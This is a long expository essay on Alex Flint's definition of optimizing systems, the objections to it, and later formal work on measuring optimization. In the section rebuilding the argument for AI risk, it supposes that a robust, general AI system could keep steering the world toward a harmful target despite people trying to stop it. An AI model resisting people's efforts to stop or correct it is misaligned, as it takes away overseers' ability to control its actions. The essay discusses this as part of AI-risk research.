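# Alex Flint on optimization and knowledge, 2020–2021

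## What Flint means by an optimizing system

Alex Flint is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Flint's June 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimization as a kind of behavior that physical systems can show. In 2021 Flint followed it with a sequence of posts about knowledge. In both projects, Flint takes a word that alignment researchers use all the time and tries to work out, without experiments, which arrangements of matter it describes.

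Flint did this work largely alone. Flint's Alignment Forum profile says "Independent AI alignment researcher", and the 2020 essay thanks OAK, a monastic community in the Berkeley hills where Flint was living. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's long-run future, awarded Flint $80,000 to continue research on optimization, knowledge and agency. *July 2021*, the fund's report on that month's grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, quotes Flint's application. Flint wanted to identify the frames "that we don't know we're using" in technical work on AI, so that researchers could decide whether to keep them. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant, rated the work among the best by independent researchers, but thought Flint sometimes lost something important when paring a problem down to its essentials.

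Both projects appeared on two linked websites. LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for technical alignment research, where only members can post directly. Researchers publish a good deal of the field's conceptual work there rather than in journals, so commenters do much of the reviewing that referees do elsewhere.

People who worry about AI want a definition of optimization mostly because their arguments rely on the word. A common worry is that training, which is itself an optimization process, will produce a system that optimizes hard for something nobody asked for. Whether that worry makes sense depends on what it takes for a system to be optimizing. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Flint's essay in January 2022, had serious reservations about it but agreed that discussions of AI risk use the term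 constantly, and that confusion follows when people use it sloppily or mean different things by it.

LessWrong's moderators curated Flint's essay (picked it out for the site's readers) in June 2020. In the site's later review of that year's posts, users nominated 400 posts, 121 reached the final vote, and 211 people voted. According to the discussion under *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, Flint's essay came 10th or 11th, depending on whose votes are counted, at the edge of the top ten or so that normally receive prizes. The site also paid for good reviews, and the thread *2020 Review* lists $200 for Kosoy's.

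### Yudkowsky's earlier measure

Flint was not starting from nothing. The usual reference point on LessWrong was an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, called *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky's idea is that an optimizer steers the world into outcomes that rank high in its preferences and that would be very unlikely to come about by themselves. Given a preference ordering and some way of measuring the space of possible outcomes, one can put a number on this. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the optimizer got, divide by the total, and take the logarithm:

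optimization power in bits = log₂ (size of the whole space ÷ size of the part that is at least as good as the actual outcome)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and only four, including the one that happened, are at least as good as the one that happened. Then the process has exerted log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits of optimization. A one-in-a-million outcome corresponds to about 20 bits. Yudkowsky offered this measure as a standard to reason against and did not expect anyone to calculate it exactly for real problems.

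Flint departs from Yudkowsky's measure in two ways. First, Yudkowsky's measure needs an agent with preferences and a separate part of the world for it to act on, while Flint considers how the whole system, including any agent, evolves under the laws of physics. In Flint's view, one often can't point to a part of the system that does the optimizing. Second, Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is, while Flint looks at whether the system still reaches it after someone interferes.

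Yudkowsky's essay already contained part of the second idea. Yudkowsky points out that if a coin always lands heads, we don't need to say that it wants to land heads. Describing a system as an optimizer is useful when we can disturb it enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict a narrow final outcome. Yudkowsky calls this an epistemic criterion because it concerns when an observer gains something from the description. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need that description, even for a human being, because it could follow the moving parts of the brain directly. Flint turns roughly the same observation into a property of the system, which either recovers from a disturbance or does not, regardless of the observer.

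Flint gives up the single number that Yudkowsky's formula yields, at least in principle, for a description of what a system can recover from. He no longer needs a preference ordering, but someone still has to say which states count as the target.

### The definition, clause by clause

In Flint's most careful definition, an optimizing system has "a tendency to evolve towards one of a set of configurations", called the target configuration set. It has this tendency from every starting point in some larger set, called the basin of attraction, and the tendency towards the same target set persists despite perturbations.

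A configuration is one complete state of the system, and the configuration space is the set of all states it could be in, under a chosen description. For a ball in a valley, the description might cover only the ball's position and velocity. For a computer, Flint insists that it cover the physical arrangement of the machine's atoms and not merely the numbers in the program, because otherwise it is easy to end up studying an inert part of the system that something else is changing. For the same reason, Flint asks that the system be physically closed, so that it includes whatever causes the changes.

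The target set may have one member or many. A ball in a valley with a single low point always ends up in the same place. If the valley has several dips, a nudge may change which one the ball settles in, but it will still settle in one of them, which is enough for the system to count as optimizing. The target set must be smaller than the basin, but Flint is not quite consistent about how much smaller. He opens the essay by describing a "small" target set and a "broad" basin, while his formal definition requires only that the basin be larger. Whether some borderline cases count as optimizing systems depends on which wording is used.

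A perturbation is a change to the system's state that comes from outside while the system is running. No system withstands every perturbation, so Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree. Flint asks along how many dimensions one can disturb the system without changing where it is heading, and how large a disturbance it can absorb along each. In Flint's example, a self-driving car crossing a city will still find its way if someone moves it to a different street, but it may not if someone changes a few critical bits in its computer's memory, even though that is a far smaller physical change.

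Every basin also has a boundary. A system pushed past it no longer moves towards its old target and, in Flint's vocabulary, "dies". The essay describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth passing beyond the boundary of its own basin. It also gives a practical reason to care about basins, which is that once people have moved the world into one, the world moves towards the target without further help. This is very convenient if they have chosen the basin well, but presumably disastrous if they haven't.

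Flint acknowledges that what the essay calls a target configuration set is an attractor in dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how states change over time according to fixed rules. An attractor is a set of states towards which nearby states evolve. If the set has a single member, it is a fixed-point attractor; if the system ends up looping through the same sequence of states forever, it is a limit cycle. Flint was unsure whether the theory also covers systems that converge along some dimensions while others stay free, as when a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley and nothing in particular happens to its color. Kosoy replied that it does, and that this is completely standard. The mathematics is therefore not new, but Flint adds the proposal that we use it to define optimization, both for computer programs and for things like building crews.

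### Building a house in a sealed chamber

One of the essay's two main examples is a building crew. Flint imagines a closed chamber that contains a team of builders, their food and beds, lighting, a power source, construction materials, a blueprint, and enough instructions and incentives to get the builders working. If nobody disturbs the chamber, it eventually contains a house that matches the blueprint.

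Suppose someone sneaks in at night, knocks out a few walls and moves the timber to the other side of the site. The next morning the builders find the timber and put the walls back. The basin of attraction is all the arrangements of viable humans and usable materials, and the target set is the far smaller number of arrangements in which the materials form the right house. Thoroughly scrambling the atoms in the chamber would take the system out of the basin, because there would be no builders or no usable materials left.

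Yudkowsky's measure would also give this house a high score, since almost no random arrangement of planks and bricks is as good. But it would give the same score to an identical house built by a crew that rigidly followed a script and never checked the result. Flint's test would distinguish the two crews, because one missing beam would have ruined the second crew's house.

### The square root of two

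The other main example is a short Python program that finds √2 by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step downhill on a function. Working through it with actual numbers shows that the essay gets the size of the basin wrong.

The function is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). At each step the program computes the slope at its current estimate, multiplies it by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from the estimate. It stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in absolute value. Flint starts it at x = 1, where the slope is −4, so the first step moves the estimate to 1.004.

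To see why the estimate converges, write x² − 2 as (x − √2)(x + √2). Each step then multiplies the error, x − √2, by exactly

1 − 0.004 · x(x + √2).

At x = 1 this factor is about 0.990. Near √2 it is about 0.984, so the error shrinks by about 1.6% per step and halves roughly every 43 steps. Starting from x = 1, the program takes about 1,300 steps to finish.

Suppose that halfway through the run someone opens a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, then 2.840, and about 200 steps after the change it is back down to about 1.44. The program still ends up within a billionth of √2, as it would have without the change. Flint stresses how unusual this is for software. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using to answer a request would likely cause a wrong answer or a crash.

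Flint notes that this robustness applies only to that one variable. If the intruder instead sets the step size to 0.2, the factor near √2 becomes 1 − 16 × 0.2 = −2.2, and small errors more than double at every step.

For the program as printed, the basin does not include every number that the computer can represent, although Flint describes the set of starting configurations that way and writes that the initial estimate can be "any number whatsoever". Each step takes x to x(1.008 − 0.004x²), and the program's behavior follows from that expression.

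| Starting estimate | What happens | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to 1.004 and keeps rising | √2 |
| 0 | The slope is zero, so the program stops at once | 0 |
| −1 | Moves to −1.004 and keeps falling | −√2 |
| 16 | Jumps to −0.256 | −√2 |
| 22 | Jumps to −20.4, then to 13.5 | √2 |
| 100 | Jumps to −3,899, then to about 237 million | Diverges |

The program reaches √2 from any positive starting point below √252 (about 15.87), unless it starts so close to zero that it stops immediately. Negative starting points of the same size lead to −√2, which is an equally good minimum of the function but not the number Flint wanted. If the starting point is between 15.87 and √502 (about 22.4), a step overshoots to the other side of zero, and the final answer depends on how many times this happens. If it is above 22.4, every step lands further from zero than the last. From 100, the estimate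 becomes too large for Python to square after five steps, and the program stops with an error.

Taken literally, Flint's description of the starting set includes every 64-bit number that Python can store, and fewer than 1% of these lead to √2. Close to half are so near zero that the program halts immediately, and about half are so large that it diverges. This count is a little unfair, because it includes an enormous number of extremely small and extremely large values that nobody would pick as a first guess. The method always works when the first guess is between 0.1 and 10.

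The program still fits the definition. Flint says in the same essay that all basins have a finite extent, and this one is narrower than he thought. The target set is still much smaller than the basin, and inside the basin the program corrects overwritten values just as he describes. The definition also allows a target set that contains both √2 and −√2, in which case the basin includes nearly everything between −22.4 and 22.4. The example supports Flint's insistence on looking at the running machine and not only at the function. The basin's outer edge lies at x² = 2 + 1/(2 × step size), so reducing the step size to 0.0001 would move the edge out to about 70.7 without changing the function.

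The program also corrects its estimate only for a limited time. The loop exits once the slope drops below 10⁻⁸, and if someone overwrites the estimate after that, it stays wrong. The builders in the chamber are similarly limited, because they eventually run out of food and power. Flint suggests adding a time limit to the definition for such cases, so that a system counts as optimizing if it tends towards its target set up to some time T. For the square-root program started at 1 and left undisturbed, T is about 1,300 steps.

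## Which systems count, and objections to the definition

The simplest system that fits Flint's definition is a ball in a valley. The ball can start anywhere on the slopes, and it ends up at the bottom even if someone pushes it on the way down. The system isn't very robust, because it only recovers from changes to the ball's position and velocity. The ball would stop if someone turned it into a cube or put a barrier across the slope. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint counts the ball alone as a weak optimizing system and the ball with the robot as a stronger one.

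The ball settles only because of friction. In a frictionless valley it would roll from side to side forever, and the system would not count as an optimizing system.

Billiard balls don't count as an optimizing system, because moving one a few inches while the others are still bouncing will probably make them all come to rest somewhere else. Flint also rules out a satellite, because it does not return to its old orbit after a push. Suppose a satellite is in a circular orbit around a perfectly round, airless planet, and a thruster increases its speed by 1%. It moves onto a slightly stretched orbit whose far side is about 4% further from the planet's center, and it stays on that orbit forever.

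Elsewhere in the essay, however, Flint gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle. An ideal orbit isn't one, because similar orbits lie on every side of it and nothing moves the satellite from one to another. A pendulum clock does have a limit cycle, since friction removes any extra swing and the falling weight makes up any shortfall. More generally, Liouville's theorem implies that in a frictionless system, a region of possible starting states, measured in both positions and momenta, keeps the same volume as the system evolves. A broad region therefore can't shrink onto a small one, and an ideal orbit can't be an attractor.

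Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, proposed the bottle cap as a test case. A cap greatly affects where the water can go, so a careless definition would make it an optimizer. Under Flint's definition, a capped bottle of water doesn't count as an optimizing system. The cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't draw in water from elsewhere, so the system isn't converging on anything. And if someone takes the cap off and tips the bottle over, nothing puts the water back.

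The whole universe barely counts as an optimizing system. Its entropy keeps rising, so it heads for a particular set of states, but that set contains nearly all possible states. Similarly, if someone starts with 100 coins showing heads and keeps flipping them at random, they will almost certainly end up with between 40 and 60 heads. About 96% of all possible arrangements fall in that range, so reaching it is only about 0.05 bits of optimization on Yudkowsky's measure.

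### Who draws the sets?

These verdicts depend on which states are in the target set. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, complained that Flint gives no criteria for how large the target set and the basin should be. She redrew the sets for the bottle, the billiard balls and the satellite.

| System | Flint's verdict | Another possible target set | Result |
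|---|---|---|---|
| Capped bottle | Doesn't count | The water is lying still | Counts, because the water settles after someone shakes the bottle |
| Billiard balls | Don't count | All the balls are at rest, wherever they stopped | Count, because friction stops them after any nudge |
| Satellite | Doesn't count | The satellite is in some stable orbit | Survives small pushes, but still doesn't converge |

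The natural reply is that the question "is this an optimizing system?" is incomplete until someone specifies the starting set and the target set. Whether the system goes from one to the other is then a matter of fact. But this makes almost any system with some friction an optimizing system for something. Another commenter argued that what matters most is whether the target set looks like a natural category to the person watching, which depends on what that person has seen before. If so, the definition again depends on the observer, and one of Flint's improvements on Yudkowsky is partly lost.

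The rule that the basin must be larger than the target set can also exclude too much. One reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which stops caring once anyone disturbs the position. Its target set and basin seem identical, like the capped bottle's. The AI could still count if the system were redrawn again to include the surroundings, so that it moves from "someone is reaching for the chess set" to "the chess set is safe and nobody is near it".

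Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, found a version of the problem that arises even if everyone agrees on the target. Take any optimizing system whose basin contains B states and whose target set contains T. Now add k dummy bits to the description, and suppose that the system resets all of them to zero at every step. Each old starting state can now occur with any of 2ᵏ settings of the dummy bits, while every target state has them all at zero:

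B / T becomes (2ᵏ × B) / T

Twenty dummy bits make the basin about a million times larger relative to the target set, although the system does nothing new of interest. A less artificial example is a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. The basin is 256 times the size of the target set for an 8-bit variable and about 18 quintillion times for a 64-bit variable, but setting the larger variable to 0 is hardly more difficult.

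Gleave suggested choosing the simplest adequate configuration space, but expected that the answer would still depend on the observer's assumptions. He wanted a guarantee that any two reasonable observers would agree to within a constant factor, but thought this might be impossible. Flint's insistence on describing the physical machine helps a little, because any dummy bits would need physical memory, but it doesn't settle which parts of the machine to leave out.

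### Target sets or rankings

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that the definition should use a target set. He asked what "evolve towards" means. The phrase is clear enough if the system must reach the target. If the system only has to get closer, we need some way to compare all the other states, and then the distinction between target states and the rest adds little.

The first of Ngo's two examples, which he credited to Ramana Kumar, is a galaxy with a big black hole in the middle. Ngo asked whether the galaxy is optimizing for a really big black hole. Matter can fall in from many starting positions, and moving a few stars around makes little difference. Flint conceded that this counts. Counting the galaxy is not obviously worse than counting the ball in the valley, but it shows how far the definition is from the kind of optimization that worries people about AI.

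The second example is someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. No set of states would satisfy this person, because at any speed they will try to go faster. Ngo therefore suggested ranking states, or assigning them utilities, while keeping Flint's robustness test. In a review, Kosoy also favored utilities, arguing that for agents some outcomes are better than others, not merely inside or outside a set.

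The worry about rankings is that every system fits some ranking. We can construct one for any system that has finitely many states and follows fixed rules. Such a system must eventually return to a state it has been in before, after which it repeats the same loop forever. We can rank each state by how few steps remain before the system joins a loop, with all the states on loops tied for best. The system then climbs the ranking from every starting point. If someone disturbs it, it climbs again from wherever they left it, so the robustness test doesn't rule out such rankings.

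The commenter ESRogs replied that target sets have the same problem. The recipe shows why, since the states on the loops form a target set that the system reaches from everywhere. Requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin excludes little besides systems in which every state is already on a loop. I don't see a reason here to prefer sets to rankings, and a ranking can handle the traveler. Flint still kept the target set in the published definition.

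### Solvers that get the answer in one pass

Another objection, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the definition requires a process that unfolds over time. A program could minimize a function by working out its derivative symbolically and solving for the point where the slope is zero, without starting from a poor estimate and gradually improving it. Wentworth asked why this program shouldn't count as an optimizer.

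Flint wondered why needing time was a fault, but found the one-pass solver fascinating. In his reply, he compared Gaussian elimination, which solves a set of linear equations in a fixed series of steps, with iterative methods, which keep improving a guess. Both can solve, for example, the equations 2x + y = 5 and x + 3y = 10, whose solution is x = 1, y = 3.

Gaussian elimination subtracts half of the first equation from the second, which gives 2.5y = 7.5. It then divides to get y = 3 and substitutes to get x = 1. If someone changes the 7.5 to 10 partway through, the program gets y = 4 and x = 0.5, and no later step corrects the mistake.

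An iterative method could instead alternate between x = (5 − y)/2 and y = (10 − x)/3, using the latest values each time. Every round divides the error in y by six. If someone overwrites y with 100, the next value of y is about 19.2, and after six rounds y is within about 0.002 of the right answer.

Under Flint's definition, the iterative solver is an optimizing system and Gaussian elimination is not, even though they give the same answer. This seems fine for identifying processes that keep reaching the same result when disturbed. But it seems wrong for identifying anything that produces unusually good outcomes, because it would exclude a one-pass planner even if its plan were very effective. I think Wentworth's example is the clearest case where the definition departs from ordinary usage.

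### Is the clause about perturbations redundant?

Kosoy made the more technical objection that the definition doesn't need its clause about perturbations. A perturbation that leaves the system inside the basin only gives it a new starting point, from which the definition already requires it to reach the target. Without the clause, the definition describes an ordinary attractor.

Kosoy is right about a single disturbance. Flint wants the description to cover the whole physical machine, so the step size in the square-root program is part of the state. Altering it therefore changes the state, though it might seem to change only the rules.

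A system that recovers from a single disturbance may not recover from repeated ones. Suppose someone overwrites the square-root program's estimate with 3 every ten steps. The estimate falls to about 2.42 each time and then jumps back to 3, so it never gets near √2, even though 3 is well inside the basin. Similarly, a series of small pushes can take a ball over the rim of a valley if each comes before the ball has rolled back.

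If we read "despite perturbations" as covering repeated disturbances, the clause adds a condition on how fast the system recovers relative to how often and how strongly it is disturbed. Flint didn't state such a condition, and his measure of robustness leaves out how often disturbances occur.

### Robustness in the Game of Life

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, made the definition precise in a much simpler world. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. Two rules determine every change on the grid. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.

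In their terms, a pattern is a particular arrangement of live and dead cells, a context is a board into which one can put it, and a property is a set of board states. Write c(p) for the board that results from putting pattern p into context c, replacing whatever was there. Then:

p is robust for property P within a set of contexts C if and only if, for every c in C, the board that starts as c(p) reaches a state in P after some number of steps.

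The basin of attraction is the largest set C for which this holds. Their counterpart to the ball in the valley is an "eater", a small stable pattern that destroys gliders (patterns that travel across the board) and then returns to its own shape. C contains boards with only the eater and gliders heading for it, and P is the single state in which the eater is alone. A block, which stays unchanged until something hits it, corresponds to the bottle cap, and a glider corresponds to the satellite.

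This version settles Ngo's question about "evolve towards", because the system has to reach P. It also answers Kosoy's complaint without needing a separate clause for disturbances. A glider that will hit the pattern at step 500 is already on the board at step 0, so one starting state can include a whole schedule of disturbances. But Krakovna and Kumar think there are probably some outside interventions that a starting state can't represent.

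The definition doesn't specify how to measure the sizes of C and P. This matters because a system looks more like an optimizer if C is larger and P is smaller. The authors considered several measures, such as counting states or finding the length of the shortest program that generates them, but didn't settle on one. They also had to correct their example of the empty board, which they had originally counted as an optimizing system because small clumps of cells placed on it die out. Such clumps also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would have counted.

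### Rankings with numbers attached

Others took up the suggestion to rank states. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, defines an optimizing system in Dovetail's *Optimization* as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. That makes the traveler who wants to go ever faster an easy case. In Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a probability distribution over the states turns the ordering into a number of bits:

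optimization of state x = −log₂(probability of a state at least as good as x)

Suppose we toss three coins and prefer more heads. The chance of at least two heads is 1/2, so a result with exactly two is worth 1 bit. The chance of three heads is 1/8, so that result is worth 3 bits, and turning the one tail over to heads adds 2 bits. When all states are equally likely, this is Yudkowsky's formula applied to the change between two states of a whole system. It doesn't require an agent that has the preferences.

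Altair acknowledges that one can always declare whatever a system did to be the ranking. *Draft: Inferring minimizers* proposes addressing this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Presumably a ranking made up to fit a trajectory will usually take about as long to write down as the trajectory itself, whereas "lower is better" is short. This is a promising answer to the problem that ESRogs and Flint discussed, but the draft doesn't develop it into a working test.

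*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) sets out two further difficulties. First, a system may get worse for a while and then much better, and the ranking alone doesn't determine whether to judge it after ten steps or a thousand. Second, a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to compare gambles. Suppose one agent has an even chance of the best and third-best outcomes, while another gets the second-best outcome 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. If the four outcomes are worth 10, 9, 8 and 0, the first agent does slightly better on average, 9 against 8.91. If they are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, the ranking is unchanged but the second agent does much better, 8.91 against 5.5.

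Using Altair's bits as values avoids this problem. But then the best optimizer is just the one that maximizes an expected reward, and it's not clear what the ranking adds. Dovetail largely accepts the point about comparisons. *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that one typically needs a probability measure or a utility function to judge which of two trajectories optimizes more strongly.

Wentworth had approached the same connection from the other side in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), which treats Flint's account as a forerunner. If we choose a code in which each extra unit of utility shortens a state's description by one bit, then making the state of the world better on average is the same as making its description shorter on average. A target set is roughly the special case in which a few states have short descriptions and all the others have long ones.

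None of this work has produced an agreed measure of optimization. *Optimisation Measures*, a follow-up to a 2023 review of the proposals, reports evidence against the hope that optimization has a general theory like Claude Shannon's theory of information. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* says that the field has no accepted formal definition. It accepts that any system with an attractor optimizes, even a boring one, but says the more interesting cases involve agents.

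### What physics allows

One reader of Flint's essay objected in 2020 that no closed physical system fits the definition, because entropy always increases. For example, a mushroom grown from spores in a sealed box looks more orderly than the dirt it came from, but there are more ways to arrange the atoms into a mushroom plus the heat it has given off than into the original dirt and spores.

Daniel C explains the problem in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025). At the smallest scale, the laws of physics are reversible, so two different starting states never become the same state. If a basin contains a million such states and all of them lead to the target set, the target set must contain at least a million states. A target set therefore can't be smaller than its basin if the system is closed, as Flint requires, and described down to the last atom.

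Flint's builders still converge on a house if we only keep track of the timber. The differences between the many possible starting arrangements have moved into things we aren't tracking, such as the warmth of the air. Likewise, a real computer that resets Gleave's dummy bits has to put the information they held somewhere else. A complete description therefore removes the basin's apparent millionfold advantage, but it also removes every other system's advantage.

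What an optimizer can do is reduce the entropy of one part of the world, meaning the uncertainty about that part's state. Daniel C distinguishes three ways to do this without reducing the total:

- It can release waste heat into the surroundings, as builders and computers do.
- It can move the uncertainty into its own memory. Suppose a switch is on or off with equal probability, and the agent has a blank memory cell. If it swaps the two, the switch is definitely off, but the memory cell now holds the random value.
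- It can use information it already has. If the memory cell already matches the switch, the agent can flip the switch whenever the cell reads "on". The switch always ends up off, the memory doesn't change, and there was only one bit of uncertainty in total before and after.

The third method relies on mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent starts with one bit of mutual information with the switch, it can set the switch without adding entropy to its memory or the surroundings. An agent that starts with none has to add a bit of entropy to one or the other.

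## Optimization without an optimizer, and how it differs from agency

Flint argues in *The ground of optimization* that we often can't single out the part of a system that does the optimizing, so the question "is X an optimizer?" need not have an answer. His main example is the human liver, which Daniel Filan had raised as a problem for Yudkowsky's definition.

Someone working to make money would soon stop earning without a liver, so the liver makes an outcome they rank highly much more likely. Under a definition of optimization based on improbable, highly ranked outcomes, the liver might therefore count as an optimizer for making money, which seems absurd.

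Flint instead treats the person and the rest of the economy as one system. The basin contains the states in which a healthy person wants money, and in the target states that person's bank balance is high. The person can get around many obstacles, so the system counts as an optimizing system. The person's liver is necessary for this, but Flint thinks it's a mistake to ask whether the liver is doing the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump really makes a car move.

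Flint still finds the word "optimizer" useful for designing intelligent systems, but he doesn't think it should be a basic concept, because only some systems divide into an optimizer and the thing it acts on.

### Duality and retargetability

Duality is the extent to which we can divide a system in this way. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system.

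The ball in the valley scores low on both. Adding a robot that wants the ball at the bottom changes this. The robot is clearly the engine and the ball is clearly the object. The robot helps the system cope with obstacles, but it also brings new weaknesses, since one cut wire or one flipped bit in critical code may disable it. (On an open slope this wouldn't matter much, because gravity would still do the job.)

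A different small change could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. Computers usually store a number's sign in a single bit, so one flipped bit might be enough. Flint suspects that this kind of change points towards something like the concept of an agent. Anyone who can find the right small changes can choose where the system goes.

Flint imagines a tree in a sealed region 100 meters on each side, with good soil and air. The tree grows towards its full size whether it starts as a seed or a sapling, and keeps doing so if someone moves the soil or cuts off a branch. Flint adds that it would grow back even if someone cut it down at the base, which is true of many broadleaf trees but not of most pines.

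Flint considers two candidates for the tree's engine. Natural selection explains how such a tree came to exist, but it isn't something inside the sealed region that makes this particular tree grow. DNA is more plausible, but there is a copy in nearly every cell, damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery. One could also call the whole tree the engine and the soil and air its materials, but then the engine is also the product, so the division doesn't tell us much.

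Flint ranks the tree between the ball and the robot in retargetability. Giving a grown tree leaves of a different shape would mean changing the genes in all of its cells at once, but one small edit would have been enough when the tree was a single fertilized cell.

### Finding the engine

Flint says that highly dual systems may withstand changes to the object but not to the engine. But a part isn't necessarily the engine just because a small change to it would wreck the system, since damage to a person's liver can stop them from earning money. Retargetability is a better test. Changes to the brain can make the person pursue something else with the same skill, which damage to the liver can't easily do.

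Wentworth raised the opposite problem, that a well-built AI would have redundant parts and so no fragile engine. Suppose a robot keeps three copies of its goal and follows the majority. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of corruption, the chance that at least two go wrong is about three in a million. Such a robot is as robust as the tree to a single microscopic accident, but it's still obvious which part is the robot. It may also be easy to retarget, since typing a new instruction is a tiny physical change too.

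Another way to find the optimizer is to imagine removing a candidate and see how much worse the outcome would be. This has the same problem with the liver. It also doesn't count the robot as an optimizer on an open slope, because the ball would have reached the bottom anyway.

In December 2023, Abram Demski and Alex Altair discussed whether Flint's approach requires imagining the system without its agent. Demski doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical way to remove an agent without first having a way to detect agents. Altair replied that Flint's framework offers an alternative, which is to score every possible trajectory of the system and compare the actual system with the average. Demski went back to the essay and found no such comparison, only a search for basins in the behavior of the whole system. Altair agreed that he had mixed Flint's ideas with his own, but they both thought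 that Flint's approach doesn't require imagining the agent gone.

Demski also thought Flint's definition suits a continuing goal, such as being president, better than a dated one, such as becoming president in 2030. Flint's optional time limit helps a little. The definition also relies on disturbances that may never happen, and Demski was suspicious of using those to reason about alignment.

### Agents inside the world

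Flint says Scott Garrabrant and Demski's earlier work on embedded agency strongly inspired the essay. Every real agent is embedded, meaning it is part of the world it acts on, but standard theories treat the agent more like someone playing a video game from outside.

Flint takes two problems from this work. First, if an agent's thinking affects the world only through the actions it chooses, it's hard to describe an agent that examines and improves its own thinking. Second, an agent that understands physics may work out which action it will take. If it knows it will turn left, asking what would happen if it turned right means reasoning from something it knows to be false, and ordinary logic permits any conclusion from a false premise.

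Flint thinks these problems arise because people start from the idea of an optimizer separate from the world. Starting from optimizing systems avoids the separation, which works well for someone describing the system from outside. But an agent inside the system still has to choose between left and right, and the essay doesn't explain how it should think about the option it won't take.

### Between AI services and agents

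Flint also relates optimizing systems to Eric Drexler's work on AI services. Drexler argues that most economically important AI systems are not goal-directed agents, and that agents are a tiny fraction of possible intelligent systems. Flint claims that optimizing systems are a smaller class than AI services but a larger class than agents, and that they deserve special attention because they can reshape the world.

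Flint gives three examples. A neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is AI, but it doesn't optimize in his sense. A tree optimizes but isn't an agent. A robot that moves a ball to a chosen place is an agent.

The middle example, a tree, is a bad fit because it isn't an AI service. In her review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy asks for an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, and complains that Flint only talks about trees. A thermostat with its heater and room would be an optimizing system, but few people would call it AI. A better candidate is a computer training a neural network by gradient descent, which corrects changes to the network's weights much as the square-root program corrects changes to its estimate.

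A tree might also count as an agent. Its shoots bend towards light and its roots grow towards water, so it does different things in different surroundings with much the same result. Whether there is anything in the middle class therefore depends on how strictly we define "agent".

Kosoy agrees that many dangerous systems were not designed as agents, but gives a different reason. Agency can arise unintentionally, and Kosoy thinks this is hard to avoid in a system powerful enough to change the world's prospects decisively. On this view, there is no separate class of dangerous AI systems that optimize but aren't agents.

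### Rebuilding the argument for AI risk

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked Flint's definition and tried to rebuild some of the field's other concepts from it:

- A task is an environment together with a target set.
- An object solves a task if adding the object to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target set.
- An object's intelligence is more general if it solves more tasks, more varied tasks, or the same tasks better.

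We can now state the argument for AI risk without mentioning what an AI wants. People will build more general AI systems because they're useful for more tasks. Such a system could move the world towards many different target sets, including some terrible for people. If the system is very robust, the world will keep moving towards the target set despite disturbances, which may include people trying to stop it.

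These definitions bring back some of the division that Flint wanted to avoid, since they credit a particular object with solving the task. For example, giving a working liver to someone without one produces an optimizing system for making money, or for almost anything else that person might want, so the liver would seem to have very general intelligence. Shah noticed a similar problem with accounting software, which forms an optimizing system for correct accounts when an accountant uses it. He suggested requiring the system to keep heading for its target even if the people in it behave differently, which would rule out both the software and the liver.

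Shah couldn't find a way to use Flint's definition to express intent alignment, which means that an AI is trying to do what its operators want. An AI that tries to help but misunderstands the situation could behave identically to one that doesn't care about helping, and cause the same disaster. Flint's definition only concerns which states a system moves toward, so it can't distinguish the two AIs by their intent.

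Flint deliberately leaves out intentions. Discussing trees, he says that we look for a central mind with central intentions because we project a picture of ourselves onto the world, and that even our own minds are less centralized than this picture suggests. He may be right, but people who want to build an AI that tries to help still need to explain what trying is.

Richard Ngo would rather define optimization by the computation that a system performs. If that computation is, for example, comparing possible actions and choosing one, then the galaxy with a black hole would not count, and a planner that finds its answer in one pass might. This definition seems closer to what worries people about AI. But applying it requires recognizing the computation inside a physical machine, which may be very hard in a large neural network. Flint's test only requires knowing how the system behaves when disturbed.

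### Does agency require learning?

Kosoy's main objection is that the definition leaves out learning. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To think constructively about AI risk, we need a concept that separates it from risks that require different solutions.
2. Flint's definition doesn't do this. Infectious microbes optimize for infection, runaway global warming optimizes for higher temperatures, and a bubble of "true vacuum" (a hypothetical lower-energy state of empty space) optimizes for expanding.
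3. What sets agents apart is that they can steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which universe they are in. This requires learning.
4. We should therefore start from agents, understood as optimization plus learning, and not from optimizing systems.

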